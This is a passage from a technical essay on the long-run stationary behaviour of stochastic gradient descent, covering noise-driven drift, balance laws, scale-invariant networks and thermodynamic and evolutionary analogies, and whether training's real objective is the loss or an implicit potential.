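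Fresh label noise also makes the weights drift along the surface. Take the loss ½(f − y)² for an example with target y and network output f. At a point where the network fits the error-free targets, an example with target error ε has gradient −ε∇f. The noise covariance is then C = σ²H, as in the earlier bowl with noise proportional to curvature. It spreads the weights by the same variance, Tσ², along every curved direction. If the valley is narrower on one side of the current point than on the other, these displacements meet a stronger pull on the narrow side. On average this pushes the weights toward the wider side, as if they were descending

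(Tσ²/2) tr H

along the surface. The drift is slow, because the distance covered per step is proportional to η². Its direction depends on how the Hessian changes along the surface, although the loss itself stays constant.

### A model with two weights

A network with output u·v·x, where u and v are its only weights, shows this drift exactly. Let r = uvx − y be the error on one example and use the loss ½r². One SGD step on this example gives

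u′ = u − ηrxv and v′ = v − ηrxu.

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms with a single factor of η cancel, which leaves

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²r²x²)(u² − v²).

With η = 0.1 and |rx| = 0.5, the imbalance u² − v² shrinks by a factor of 0.9975 per step, so it halves in about 277 steps. The loss depends only on the product uv, so it does not favor balanced weights.

Suppose the best product is 1 and the weights start at u = 4 and v = 0.25, so the imbalance is about 16. If |rx| stays near 0.5, the imbalance falls to 0.1 in roughly 2,000 steps. For x = 1, the curvature across the surface is u² + v², so the curvature falls from about 16 to 2 while the product fluctuates around 1. The average rate matches the drift down (Tσ²/2) tr H.

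Without label noise, the error soon vanishes and the imbalance stops changing. For example, with x = 1, initial weights u = 4 and v = 0.125, and an initial error of −0.5, the error shrinks by about 40 per cent per step, and the imbalance falls by only about 0.4 per cent in total.

Using a batch of B examples replaces rx with its average over the batch. Near the minimum, the mean square of that average is B times smaller, so with 100 examples per batch the imbalance would take about 27,700 steps to halve. Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance at a rate of 2λ per unit of time. With the same settings but one example per batch, the noise has the same effect on the imbalance as weight decay with λ = 0.0125.

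### The law of balance

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* extends the calculation to any two groups of weights, u and w, that have a rescaling symmetry, meaning that multiplying u by a positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have this symmetry in a ReLU network, where neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers also have it.

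The symmetry implies that u·∇ᵤℓ = w·∇_wℓ for every example. When we subtract the equation for ‖w‖² from the one for ‖u‖², the downhill terms therefore cancel, and so does the Brownian noise. Only the average outward push from the noise remains:

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = 2T [tr Cᵤ − tr C_w],

where Cᵤ and C_w are the gradient noise covariances of the two groups. If u is large and w is small, the gradients for w are large and those for u are small, so the noise enlarges w faster. As long as neither trace is zero, the two are equal at exactly one point along each rescaling curve. SGD moves toward this point at any nonzero temperature, though it takes longer when the temperature is low.

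The traces can differ even when the norms are equal. The researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network to reproduce its random inputs, with random errors in the targets. The norms of the two layers became only approximately equal, but the two noise terms balanced closely.

For the model with two weights, the researchers compared SGD with gradient descent plus isotropic Gaussian noise. After 500 steps, the SGD runs lay on u² = v², while the other runs were still spreading along the surface. They would keep spreading, because the integral of exp(−L/T) over the two weights is infinite. Without noise, very small steps keep u² − v² at its initial value. Because SGD collapses onto a lower-dimensional set than a Bayesian posterior covers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite. The Bayesian sampling scheme of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei therefore fails when this symmetry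 is present.

### The exact distribution and its transition

Once u = v, the product a = uv follows a one-dimensional equation, which the paper solves exactly for the continuous model. Suppose that x is a standard Gaussian input and the target is y = kx plus a fresh error of variance σ², with k positive. If σ is much larger than k, the exact density is close to

p(a) ∝ a^(k/(2Tσ²) − 3/2) exp(−a/(2Tσ²)), for a > 0.

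This is a gamma distribution, with mean k − Tσ² and variance 2Tσ²(k − Tσ²). Its peak is at k − 3Tσ² while that number is positive, and at zero otherwise. For k = 1 and σ = 10, it gives these approximate values:

| Temperature T | Learning rate with B = 1 | Most likely a | Average a | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
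| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.009 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 or higher | 0.02 or higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is lowest at a = 1 in every row. At T = 0.005, the most likely weights are u = v = 0, which is a saddle of the loss. The earlier theorem that SGD favours minima over saddles at small learning rates requires noise in every direction, so it does not apply here. The noise is zero at this saddle because both gradients are proportional to weights that are zero.

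The spread of a first grows with the temperature and then falls to zero, which the paper calls fluctuation inversion. In the exact solution, the collapse occurs at

T_c = E[xy]/Var(xy) = k/(2k² + σ²),

which is 0.0098 in this example. To see why, suppose that u and v are both close to zero. Each step then multiplies both weights by about 1 + ηξ, where ξ is the batch average of xy. The mean of ξ is k, so the weights grow on average. But random multiplication also has a cost. For example, a gain of 50 per cent followed by a loss of 50 per cent leaves only 75 per cent. In the continuous model, the average change in log u per step is

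ηk − η²Var(xy)/(2B),

which is negative when T exceeds T_c. The weights then shrink toward zero, where the gradient noise vanishes, so they never recover. In this sense the change at T_c is a phase transition, since a slightly higher temperature replaces a spread-out distribution with a single point.

Below T_c, the exact distribution has a positive width that does not shrink with time. For two layers, this contradicts the suspicion that label noise eventually leaves a single point. The mean also lies below s, by about Tσ², rather than slightly above it as the deep linear study predicted. The average drift does vanish above s, but the noise is stronger at larger a, which lowers the mean.

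The paper also gives a solution for deeper networks. With three or more layers, the formula has no such collapse at zero, because the random relative changes in the weights shrink as the weights do. At large a, the density falls as a power of a that depends only on the depth, from a^(-7/2) for two layers towards a^(-5) for very deep networks.

### Why the starting point can matter forever

A process is ergodic if a long enough run visits every region with the same frequencies, wherever it starts. The model with two weights is not ergodic. A run that starts at u = v = 0 stays there, while below T_c a run that starts with small positive weights spreads over the distribution above. If a run starts with u = −v, the product uv is negative, and in the continuous model uv shrinks to zero without becoming positive.

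A network can have several such pairs in parallel, with an output equal to x times the sum of their products. Once each pair is balanced and has a positive product, every step multiplies all the weights by the same factor, 1 − ηrx, so the ratios between the products never change. Each set of ratios has its own stationary distribution, and further training cannot move the network from one distribution to another. With three or more layers, the nonzero products instead become equal in size.

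The model also predicts that a stationary two-layer network never has a product of the wrong sign. In an experiment with the tanh function, two-layer networks avoided the wrong sign, but one-layer networks sometimes settled on it. A tanh network has the rescaling symmetry only approximately, when its weights are small. Large networks may not retain such exact memory, because the conserved ratios depend on a very simple architecture.

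### When the scale of the weights has no effect

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. The loss then depends only on the direction of the weights just before such a layer, not on their norm ‖w‖, so it is constant along each line from the origin.

The batch gradient has no component along this line, so it is perpendicular to w. It is also inversely proportional to ‖w‖, because a step of given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Let g be the size of the batch gradient when the norm is one. A step with weight decay λ first multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and then adds a perpendicular vector of length ηg/‖w‖. By Pythagoras' theorem,

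‖w′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

Every gradient step lengthens the weights and weight decay shortens them. Setting the new norm equal to the old one and dropping the tiny term η²λ² gives

‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ).

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the right side is 100, so the norm settles at 3.16. The weights then turn by ηg/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ) = 0.01 radians per step. The gradient size g cancels out of this angle because larger gradients also lead to a larger weight norm. Weight decay in such a network sets how fast the weights turn rather than how large the output is. Without weight decay, the norm grows without limit, the turning slows and no stationary distribution exists.

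The norm takes about 1/(4ηλ) steps to adjust, which is 5,000 steps here. If we cut η tenfold, the turning angle immediately falls tenfold, to 0.001 radians. The norm then shrinks over about 50,000 steps, and the angle rises to √(2ηλ) = 0.0032 radians. Cutting the learning rate therefore reduces the angle less in the long run than it does at first.

### The ideal-gas account

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, rewrite this balance as a law of physics. They first assume that the noise has the same variance σ² in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the weights, measured at unit norm for the batch size in use. The full gradient adds nothing to the norm in the continuous model, so g² becomes (d − 1)σ². The directions then follow a Gibbs distribution exp(−L/τ), with temperature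 τ = ησ²/(2‖w‖²), and the balance of the norm becomes

λ · ‖w‖²/2 = (d − 1)/2 · τ.

An ideal gas obeys the same equation, in which pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. Weight decay acts as the pressure and half the squared norm as the volume. The stationary distribution also minimises an analogue of the Gibbs free energy,

(average loss) − τ · (entropy) + λ‖w‖²/2.

A longer weight vector has a larger sphere of directions to spread over, which raises the entropy, and weight decay limits the length.

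The gas law itself is only the equation for the norm in another notation. The analogy is more useful for its prediction about the entropy S:

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2,

where each derivative holds the other setting fixed. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested four predictions in a three-dimensional simulation with isotropic noise: the norm, the minimised free energy, the entropy relation and a way of changing η and λ that leaves the entropy constant. All four held closely.

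In a real network the noise is anisotropic, so the implicit potential replaces the loss in the free energy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues follow Chaudhari and Soatto in assuming that this potential does not depend on the learning rate, which is not true in general. They also don't know the potential, so in networks they could directly test only the predictions for the norm and the entropy.

For these tests they trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each setting. The network was fully scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling all its weights left the output unchanged. The noise strength σ² varied mainly with the product ηλ. When they put the measured σ² into the formula, the predicted norm closely matched the observed one except at large learning rates and strong weight decay. There the full gradient, which the continuous model leaves out of the balance,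 made the norm larger than predicted.

The two sides of the entropy relation differed by at most about 3 per cent, even though the researchers had to estimate entropy in 43,692 dimensions from only 1,000 snapshots of the weights. Such an estimate has a large bias, but they assumed that the bias was the same at every setting and so would cancel when they took derivatives. Before taking the derivatives, they smoothed the noisy estimates with a quadratic fit.

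### The same relation without equilibrium

In October 2026, Itin showed that the entropy relation follows from scale symmetry alone. Take an SGD run on a fully scale-invariant network and change it as follows:

1. Multiply the learning rate η by a positive number α.
2. Divide the weight decay λ by α.
3. Multiply the initial weights by √α.
4. Use the same batches in the same order.

The shrinkage factor 1 − ηλ is unchanged. The gradient at the longer weights is smaller by a factor of √α, but the learning rate is larger by a factor of α, so each step is √α times its original length. Every weight in the new run is therefore exactly √α times its value in the original run at every step.

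The two runs have the same directions and the same losses at every step. The stationary entropy changes only because the sphere is larger, with its area growing by a factor of α^((d−1)/2). The entropy therefore rises by (d − 1)/2 · log α, which for small changes is the relation above. The argument doesn't require Gaussian noise, small steps, a Gibbs distribution or detailed balance. It also explains why σ² varied mainly with ηλ, since corresponding runs with the same product have identical directions.

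The agreement within 3 per cent is therefore good evidence that the symmetry held and that the entropy estimates were consistent, but it is not evidence of thermal equilibrium. It also doesn't test how the entropy depends on ηλ, because any error in the estimates that depends only on this product cancels out of the relation.

AdamW needs a different scaling. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so making all gradients smaller leaves the steps unchanged, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying η by α therefore multiplies the steps by α, and we must multiply the weights by α as well, instead of √α. The area of the sphere then grows by α^(d−1), and the entropy relation for AdamW is

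∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = d − 1,

twice the value for SGD.

Itin tested the norm scaling that both relations depend on. In a simulation on a sphere, multiplying η by 4 and dividing λ by 4 increased the squared norm by a factor of 4.000 for SGD and 16.007 for AdamW, close to the predicted 4 and 16. In the narrow ResNet-18, the predicted scaling held within 0.8 to 4.3 per cent as η varied by a factor of 100. All of these runs used one random seed. SGD runs with the same settings but different seeds differed by 3 to 10 per cent in squared norm, far more than their statistical errors. Either the runs had not settled, or they had reached different stationary states, which the symmetry allows.

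Most practical networks also have some weights that are not scale-invariant, such as a trained output layer. The relations remain exact if the learning rate and weight decay of those weights stay fixed while the other settings change. If all the settings change together, the relations can fail. In a simulation with three spheres and one additional trained weight, the value predicted without accounting for that weight's response was 30, but the measured value was 34.96.

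The norm balance survives in these mixed networks too. Itin shows that in any stationary state of plain SGD, each scale-invariant group of weights satisfies

(2ηλ − η²λ²) · (mean of ‖w‖²) = η² · (mean squared batch gradient).

The batch gradient here includes both the noise and the full gradient, so the formula also accounts for the larger weight norms that Sadrtdinov and colleagues found at large learning rates. In the narrow ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the squared norm was 4 to 9 per cent above the value based on noise alone when ηλ was at most 0.0001, and 19 to 45 per cent above it when ηλ was between 0.002 and 0.005.

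The circulation between coupled groups described earlier can occur even when the norms are exactly balanced. Itin simulated two coupled spheres whose directions had different noise temperatures. Both norms were balanced, yet the lagged covariances between the spheres differed forward and backward in time. When one temperature was 2.1 times the other, the difference was −0.000296, close to the predicted −0.000298. With nearly equal temperatures, it was about 60 times smaller.

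## Judging whether training pursues its loss

Researchers often say that SGD minimises the training loss. The results on stationary behaviour make this statement ambiguous, because the weights never stop moving and may spend most of their time where some other function is lowest. It can mean any of four things:

- **Descent:** at any given weights, the average step points down the loss.
- **Preference:** in the long run, the weights spend more time where the loss is lower.
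- **Recovery:** after a disturbance, training brings the weights back to low loss.
- **Response:** when someone changes the loss, the place where the weights end up changes with it.

### Descent

If SGD draws each batch independently, the average step at w is exactly −η∇L(w), regardless of the noise, the loss or the learning rate. Shuffling makes this slightly inexact, because after the first step of an epoch the remaining batches no longer average to the full gradient. The other three claims hold less generally.

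A step that points downhill on average can still raise the loss on average, because the noise also pushes the weights up the sides of the valley. For small steps, the expected change in the loss is

η [−|∇L|² + T tr(HC)].

The loss therefore falls on average only where |∇L|² is larger than T tr(HC). For one weight with L = w²/2 and C = 1, this happens only when the weight is more than √T from the minimum, which is one standard deviation of the stationary distribution. A Gaussian weight is within one standard deviation 68 per cent of the time, so for 68 per cent of a long run, the loss rises on average even though the average step points downhill. With 100 such weights, the figure is 52 per cent.

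Once the distribution is stationary, the bracketed expression averages to zero over the run. The pull toward lower loss is as strong as before, but on average the noise raises the loss as much as the pull lowers it.

Ignashin and colleagues describe SGD as deterministic descent in a loss landscape that changes with every batch. In this description, each step descends the loss of its own batch, and L is only the average of the functions that SGD descends. The noise and the pull toward lower L then both come from the losses on single examples.

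### Preference

With isotropic, constant noise, a lower loss always means a higher stationary density. With other noise, this can fail even between two minima, as in the earlier example where a shallow well had a higher density than a deeper one.

Azizian and colleagues proved that, at small learning rates, SGD still favours minima of the loss over saddles, but not necessarily the lowest minimum.

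Whether the weights "favour" low loss also depends on what we compare them with. Suppose one weight moves on a bounded interval under noise of variance C, with no pull at all. Its stationary density is p₀, proportional to 1/C, so it spends more time where the noise is weak. Adding the loss multiplies this density by

exp(−(1/T) ∫ (L′/C) dw),

which falls wherever L rises. Compared with noise alone, the loss always moves probability downhill within a valley. When there are two valleys, these local shifts can still add up in favour of the higher one, because dividing by C gives the slopes different weights.

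### Recovery

In the one-weight example with η = 0.1, the standard deviation was 0.04. If we move the weight to w = 1, each step shrinks its average displacement by a tenth, so after 30 steps the average displacement is down to about 0.04, or about one standard deviation.

In a quadratic bowl with several weights and constant noise, the weights return to the minimum, on average, along the path of noiseless gradient descent on L. We can therefore predict this path from L alone. To predict it from the implicit potential Φ, we would also need to know C and Q, because the pull on the weights equals −(C + Q)∇Φ.

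Larger pushes give less support to the claim that training pursues its loss. In the two-well example at T = 0.1, a run pushed out of the deeper well A stays in B for about 3,000 relaxation times. A run pushed from B into A returns after about 150 relaxation times to B, where its loss is higher than it was just after the push.

Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley and a computer running gradient descent both meet this definition. A billiard table does not, because moving one ball changes where all the others come to rest. Flint applies the definition to the whole physical system, including the computer, and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. SGD can recover from a change to the weights but generally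 not from a corrupted program.

The definition identifies a set of targets, but many functions can be lowest on the same set. In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, L and Φ have the same minimum, so recovery to that minimum is no evidence for one over the other as the objective. The earlier network with output u·v·x is more informative because, under fresh label noise, training removes any imbalance between u and v, although the loss depends only on their product. The target is smaller than the set of weights with the lowest loss, and only the noise explains the difference.

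Recovery does not require anything like intention. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, distinguishes agents from other optimising processes by whether they are "trying" to bring about changes, which a ball rolling into a valley is not. By that distinction, SGD is closer to the ball, since a slope and a current position are enough to produce each step.

### Response

Flint also asks whether a very small change can give a system a new target, a property he calls retargetability. SGD is highly retargetable because changing one line of the loss function, or relabeling the data, can make the same program settle around different parameters. If we move the minimum of a quadratic loss by a distance a and keep the noise the same, the whole stationary distribution moves by a.

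Multiplying every example's loss by 3 multiplies the gradient by 3 and C by 9, which has exactly the same effect as tripling the learning rate. For small steps, the variance of the weights triples, whereas it would fall to a third if the process followed exp(−L/T).

In the two-well example, the odds depend heavily on how we change the loss. Well B keeps its depth of 0.8 and noise variance of 1 throughout. We calculate the odds at T = 0.1, using only the exponential factor.

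| Change inside well A | Depth of A in L | Noise variance in A | Depth of A in V | Favoured well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | B, 20 to 1 |
| Double every example's gradient | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | B, 240 to 1 |
| Add the same function to every example's loss | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | A, 7 to 1 |
| Make the examples' gradients agree more | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | A, 7 to 1 |

Doubling every gradient makes A twice as deep in the loss, yet SGD spends less time there. Adding the same function to every example's loss, such as a penalty on the weights, has the expected effect because it changes the slope but not the differences between the examples' gradients. The last change leaves L unchanged but still reverses where SGD spends more time.

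### The case for Φ as the real objective

In an actual dataset, we can change the noise without changing the loss by adding a linear term bᵢ·w to the loss on each example i, with the vectors bᵢ chosen to sum to zero. This leaves the average loss L and its gradient unchanged at every w, but it shifts each example's gradient by bᵢ and so changes how the gradients vary across examples.

In the bowl with H = diag(1, 3) and C = I, suppose the bᵢ are uncorrelated with the existing differences between gradients and have covariance diag(0, 2). Then C becomes diag(1, 3), and Φ changes from L to ½(w₁² + w₂²). The two training problems have the same loss everywhere but different long-run behaviour. Φ describes where the weights spend their time in both cases, which is the main reason for calling it the real objective.

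Chaudhari and Soatto come close to that conclusion in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They write that SGD "helps itself to a potential" whose properties lead to good generalisation. Other authors treat the loss as the intended objective and the effect of noise as a departure from it. *SGD Understood through Probability Current* describes a bias toward regions where the loss varies little between examples, and johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, likewise treats drift toward weaker noise as an addition to the intended descent. These accounts describe largely the same mathematics, so we need some further reason to prefer one.

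In Bayesian sampling, it makes sense to call Φ the objective because somebody specifies Φ first and builds a process to match it, whereas nobody specifies Φ in ordinary training. For example, Adhikari and colleagues wanted the stationary distribution to equal a given posterior over the weights, so they designed SGWORLD, an algorithm that adds artificial noise to training with batches drawn without replacement. On a problem with a known posterior, SGWORLD converged to that posterior orders of magnitude faster, as a function of the learning rate, than the standard noise-adding method.

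### A potential that every process has

A traffic light that is red for 60 seconds and green for 30 also has an implicit potential, equal to minus T times the logarithm of the share of time it spends on each color. This potential is lower for red than for green by T log 2, but it only restates the timings, so it would be strange to conclude that the light pursues red.

The same objection applies to Φ, because every positive stationary density has such a potential. The theorem that training lowers the average of Φ minus T times the entropy doesn't answer the objection, since it is equally general. The biologist Yoh Iwasa already published such a result in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988), and according to the abstract, the technique applies to any Markov process with a positive steady state.

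If we compute Φ from a histogram of the weights, we can't then use Φ to explain the histogram. To explain it, we would have to obtain Φ from other measurements and use it to predict something new. Chaudhari and Soatto reply that the gradient and the noise covariance determine Φ, so it does more than restate the density. This is right in principle if the stationary distribution is unique, but we can't use Φ to predict anything until somebody computes it from the gradient and the noise covariance.

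Near a single minimum, the predictions of Adhikari and colleagues and of Ignashin and colleagues matched the variances they measured. The theory behind Φ explains something in such cases, but the variances could have been predicted from H and C alone, without a potential. Φ would add more to predictions of which distant valley a large network ends up in, but it is also much harder to compute there.

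In the thermodynamic version, Sadrtdinov and colleagues also define temperature, pressure and volume by requiring that the corresponding potential be lowest at the stationary distribution. Finding that the stationary distribution minimises this potential is therefore not evidence for the theory. Evidence has to come from separate predictions, such as how the length of the weight vector changes with the learning rate.

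### One loss, many potentials

The temperature-dependent term in Φ for one weight, T log C, can move the lowest point of Φ from one well to another. Suppose well A has a depth of 2.0 in the loss and a noise variance of 2, while well B has a depth of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1. Dividing each depth by its noise variance gives depths in V of 1.0 and 0.9, so A is 0.1 lower in V. The term T log C raises A by 0.69T relative to B. Φ is therefore lower in A by about 0.03 at T = 0.1, but lower in B by about 0.04 at T = 0.2.

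Doubling the learning rate would thus move the supposed objective from one well to the other, even though the data and the loss stay the same. Yet even at T = 0.2 the weights would spend slightly more time in A, about 54 per cent if the curvatures are equal. The greater noise in A makes its probability peak lower but also wider, so more of the total probability lies around it.

Φ also depends on how batches are drawn. One could still call Φ the objective of the whole procedure, including its settings. A schedule that lowers the learning rate would then change the objective throughout training, although the developer set only one loss.

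Φ cannot replace the loss, because it depends on L as well as C. Without the gradient of L, the noise would usually spread the weights without limit, and there would be no stationary density from which to define Φ.

### How the peak depends on coordinates

Suppose that w has a Gaussian stationary distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Its peak is at w = 0. Now describe the same run with y = eʷ instead of w. Nothing about the network or its training changes, only the label we give to each setting. To keep the probability of every region the same, the density in y must be the density in w divided by dy/dw = eʷ. It is therefore proportional to

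exp(−w²/0.2 − w).

The exponent is largest at w = −0.1, where y ≈ 0.905. So the most likely network is the one at w = 0 if we describe the run with w, but the one at w = −0.1 if we describe it with y. The loss doesn't depend on this choice, because a network makes the same errors whether we label it by w or by y.

A suitable choice of coordinate makes Φ constant. Let u be the fraction of time that the weight spends below w. The density in u is uniform, so Φ has no minimum for training to pursue. The probability that the weight lies in a given region doesn't depend on the coordinate. For example, the weight is below zero half the time in all three descriptions.

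One reason to prefer w is that SGD takes its steps in w. Training on y would be a different algorithm, in which a step changes w by about −ηL′(w)/y² instead of −ηL′(w). The direction of steepest descent also depends on the coordinates, so the descent claim needs this choice too. Using the trained weights makes Φ definite for a given run, but the peak, unlike the loss, is still not a property of the networks themselves.

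A better remedy is to divide p by the noise-only density p₀. Both densities pick up the same factor in new coordinates, so the ratio stays the same at every network. With one weight,

−T log(p/p₀) = ∫ (L′/C) dw,

up to a constant. The term T log C has cancelled, so this relative potential doesn't depend on the temperature either. For a real network, however, the reference density is rather artificial, because the gradient noise comes from the same examples as the loss and we cannot simply run one without the other.

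The problem also shrinks at low temperature. Changing coordinates from w to y adds T log |dy/dw| to Φ. This term vanishes as T goes to zero, while differences in the quasi-potential V stay the same. In the Gaussian example, the shift in the peak equals the variance, so the shift is 32 per cent of the standard deviation when the variance is 0.1 and 3 per cent when the variance is 0.001.

V is therefore a better candidate for an objective than Φ. It doesn't depend on coordinates or temperature, and we can compute it without a histogram. But at low temperature, escaping a valley can take so long that V doesn't determine which valley any practical run ends up in.

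### Free fitness in evolution

Evolutionary biologists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Natural selection favours fitter variants, but in a finite population chance also affects which variants spread, a process called genetic drift. Iwasa introduced free fitness, which is the average of an index (in many cases the logarithm of the population's mean fitness) plus an entropy term. Free fitness rises until the population reaches its steady state, but fitness itself may not.

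Sella and Hirsh (2005) worked this out in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* for a family of models in which one genotype at a time takes over the population. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that the stationary distribution in these models has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, with log fitness in place of negative energy and population size in place of inverse temperature. Mutation contributes a further factor.

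For example, suppose one DNA sequence binds a protein well and has a log fitness 0.01 higher than each of 1,000 sequences that bind it less well. If mutations are rare and favour none of the sequences, *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives each a probability proportional to exp(2N × log fitness), where N is the effective population size. With N = 100, the best sequence has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and the others have a total weight of 1,000, so the population has the best sequence less than 1 per cent of the time. With N = 1,000, its weight is e²⁰, and the population has it nearly always. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* concludes more generally that small populations dominated by drift maximise a combination of fitness and the number of available sequences.

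Free fitness has the same form as the quantity in the 2017 theorem on SGD, with the sign reversed. It also faces the same triviality objection, to which biologists have a good answer: the index is often a fitness that they can measure separately. The theory also has consequences beyond the shape of the steady state. Sella and Hirsh showed that beneficial and harmful substitutions are equally frequent at steady state, contrary to a basic assumption of an established theory of molecular evolution. *On the Application of Statistical Physics to Evolutionary Biology* (Barton and Coe, 2009) used the analogy to justify an approximation for how quantitative traits change.

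The analogy with SGD fails in an important respect, because fitness enters the stationary density unaltered. When a variant with selective advantage s has frequency x in a population of size N, selection changes x by about s x(1 − x) per generation, and drift gives that change a variance of x(1 − x)/N. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so it cancels when we solve for zero current, and the density is the neutral density times exp(2Nsx), where s x is the fitness.

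In SGD the pull is −∇L and the noise covariance is proportional to C, so C does not cancel. Adhikari and colleagues identify this as the reason ordinary SGD does not reach equilibrium, while the simplest models of evolution do. In those models, the matrix that turns a force into motion is proportional to the noise covariance, a condition known as the Einstein relation. If the pull in SGD were −C∇L, the long-run density would be the neutral density times exp(−L/T), whenever the noise alone has an equilibrium. We could then say that training pursues the loss while noise opposes it, just as biologists say that selection pursues fitness while drift opposes it. With the actual pull, noise also changes how much different parts of the loss affect the long-run density.

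Biologists have equations for evolution but still disagree about what to call its objective. Birch (2015) describes conflicting paradigms over whether natural selection maximises fitness at all. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions the choice of population size as inverse temperature, because the stationary distribution depends only on the product of inverse temperature and energy. The stationary density of SGD likewise determines only the ratio Φ/T. Multiplying Φ and T by the same constant leaves the density unchanged, so the height of Φ has no meaning without a convention for T.

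### What a persistent current adds

A stationary current J produces motion that doesn't lower any function of the weights overall. Take any smooth function f. The average rate at which the current changes it is

∫ J·∇f dw = −∫ f ∇·J dw = 0,

because a stationary current has zero divergence. If the current lowers f in one region, it raises f by the same total amount elsewhere. In the quadratic bowl with correlated noise, it never lowers Φ anywhere, and its climbs and descents in the loss cancel over each lap.

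This motion is a problem for the idea that training pursues any single function, including Φ. Processes with the same Φ can have different currents, as in the 2017 double-well example, where the strength of the circulation could be chosen freely. A complete description of long-run behavior must therefore include both the density and the current.

Training can also be compared with evolution. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, define fitness flux as the selective advantage of each change multiplied by its size, and add it up over a population's history. Suppose that variant 2 beats variant 1, variant 3 beats variant 2 and variant 1 beats variant 3, as in rock-paper-scissors, each with an advantage of 0.01. After three replacements, the total flux is 0.03. Selection favoured every replacement, but no fitness function can have risen at every step,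 because the population is back where it started.

Loops in SGD arise because the noise and the curvature of the loss have different axes. The pull on the weights still comes from the gradient of a loss, so the changes in loss around any closed loop add up to zero. The resulting current is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences, which would rank one network above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first.

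### What counts as the base objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, the base optimizer. It defines the *base objective* as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems". In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return.

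The word "using" suggests that the criterion is the loss, because SGD computes gradients of the loss on batches of examples, and no part of the program computes Φ, V or C. A function that the program never evaluates may describe the result of training very accurately without being the criterion that produces it. On this view, noise affects how well SGD applies the criterion without changing what the criterion is.

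But SGD doesn't evaluate L either. It computes only the slopes of batch losses at the current weights, and these don't show which of two distant valleys is deeper. Which valley the weights end up in depends on the starting point, the noise along the route and the length of the run. So if "select between different possible systems" refers to the choice between valleys, naming L as the criterion gives the wrong answer in cases like the two-well example.

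The definition fits L well when the possible systems lie in one valley, where the average step, the recovery from small disturbances and the response to a moved minimum all follow the loss. When they lie in different valleys, L is only one of the things that determine which valley training reaches. The single-example losses and the rule for drawing batches describe the developer's choices more completely, since together they determine both the average step and the noise. L is the average of those losses, so it omits the differences between examples that produce the noise. V and Φ describe consequences of the developer's choices and can be more useful than L for predicting a long run.

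None of L, V and Φ is the trained network's goal, because they rank settings of the weights, while a goal of the network would rank the outputs it could produce with its weights fixed. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective that a learned system itself uses to choose between outputs a *mesa-objective*, and they note that a trained system need not have one. Even if Φ were the real objective of training, the trained network might have a different objective or none.
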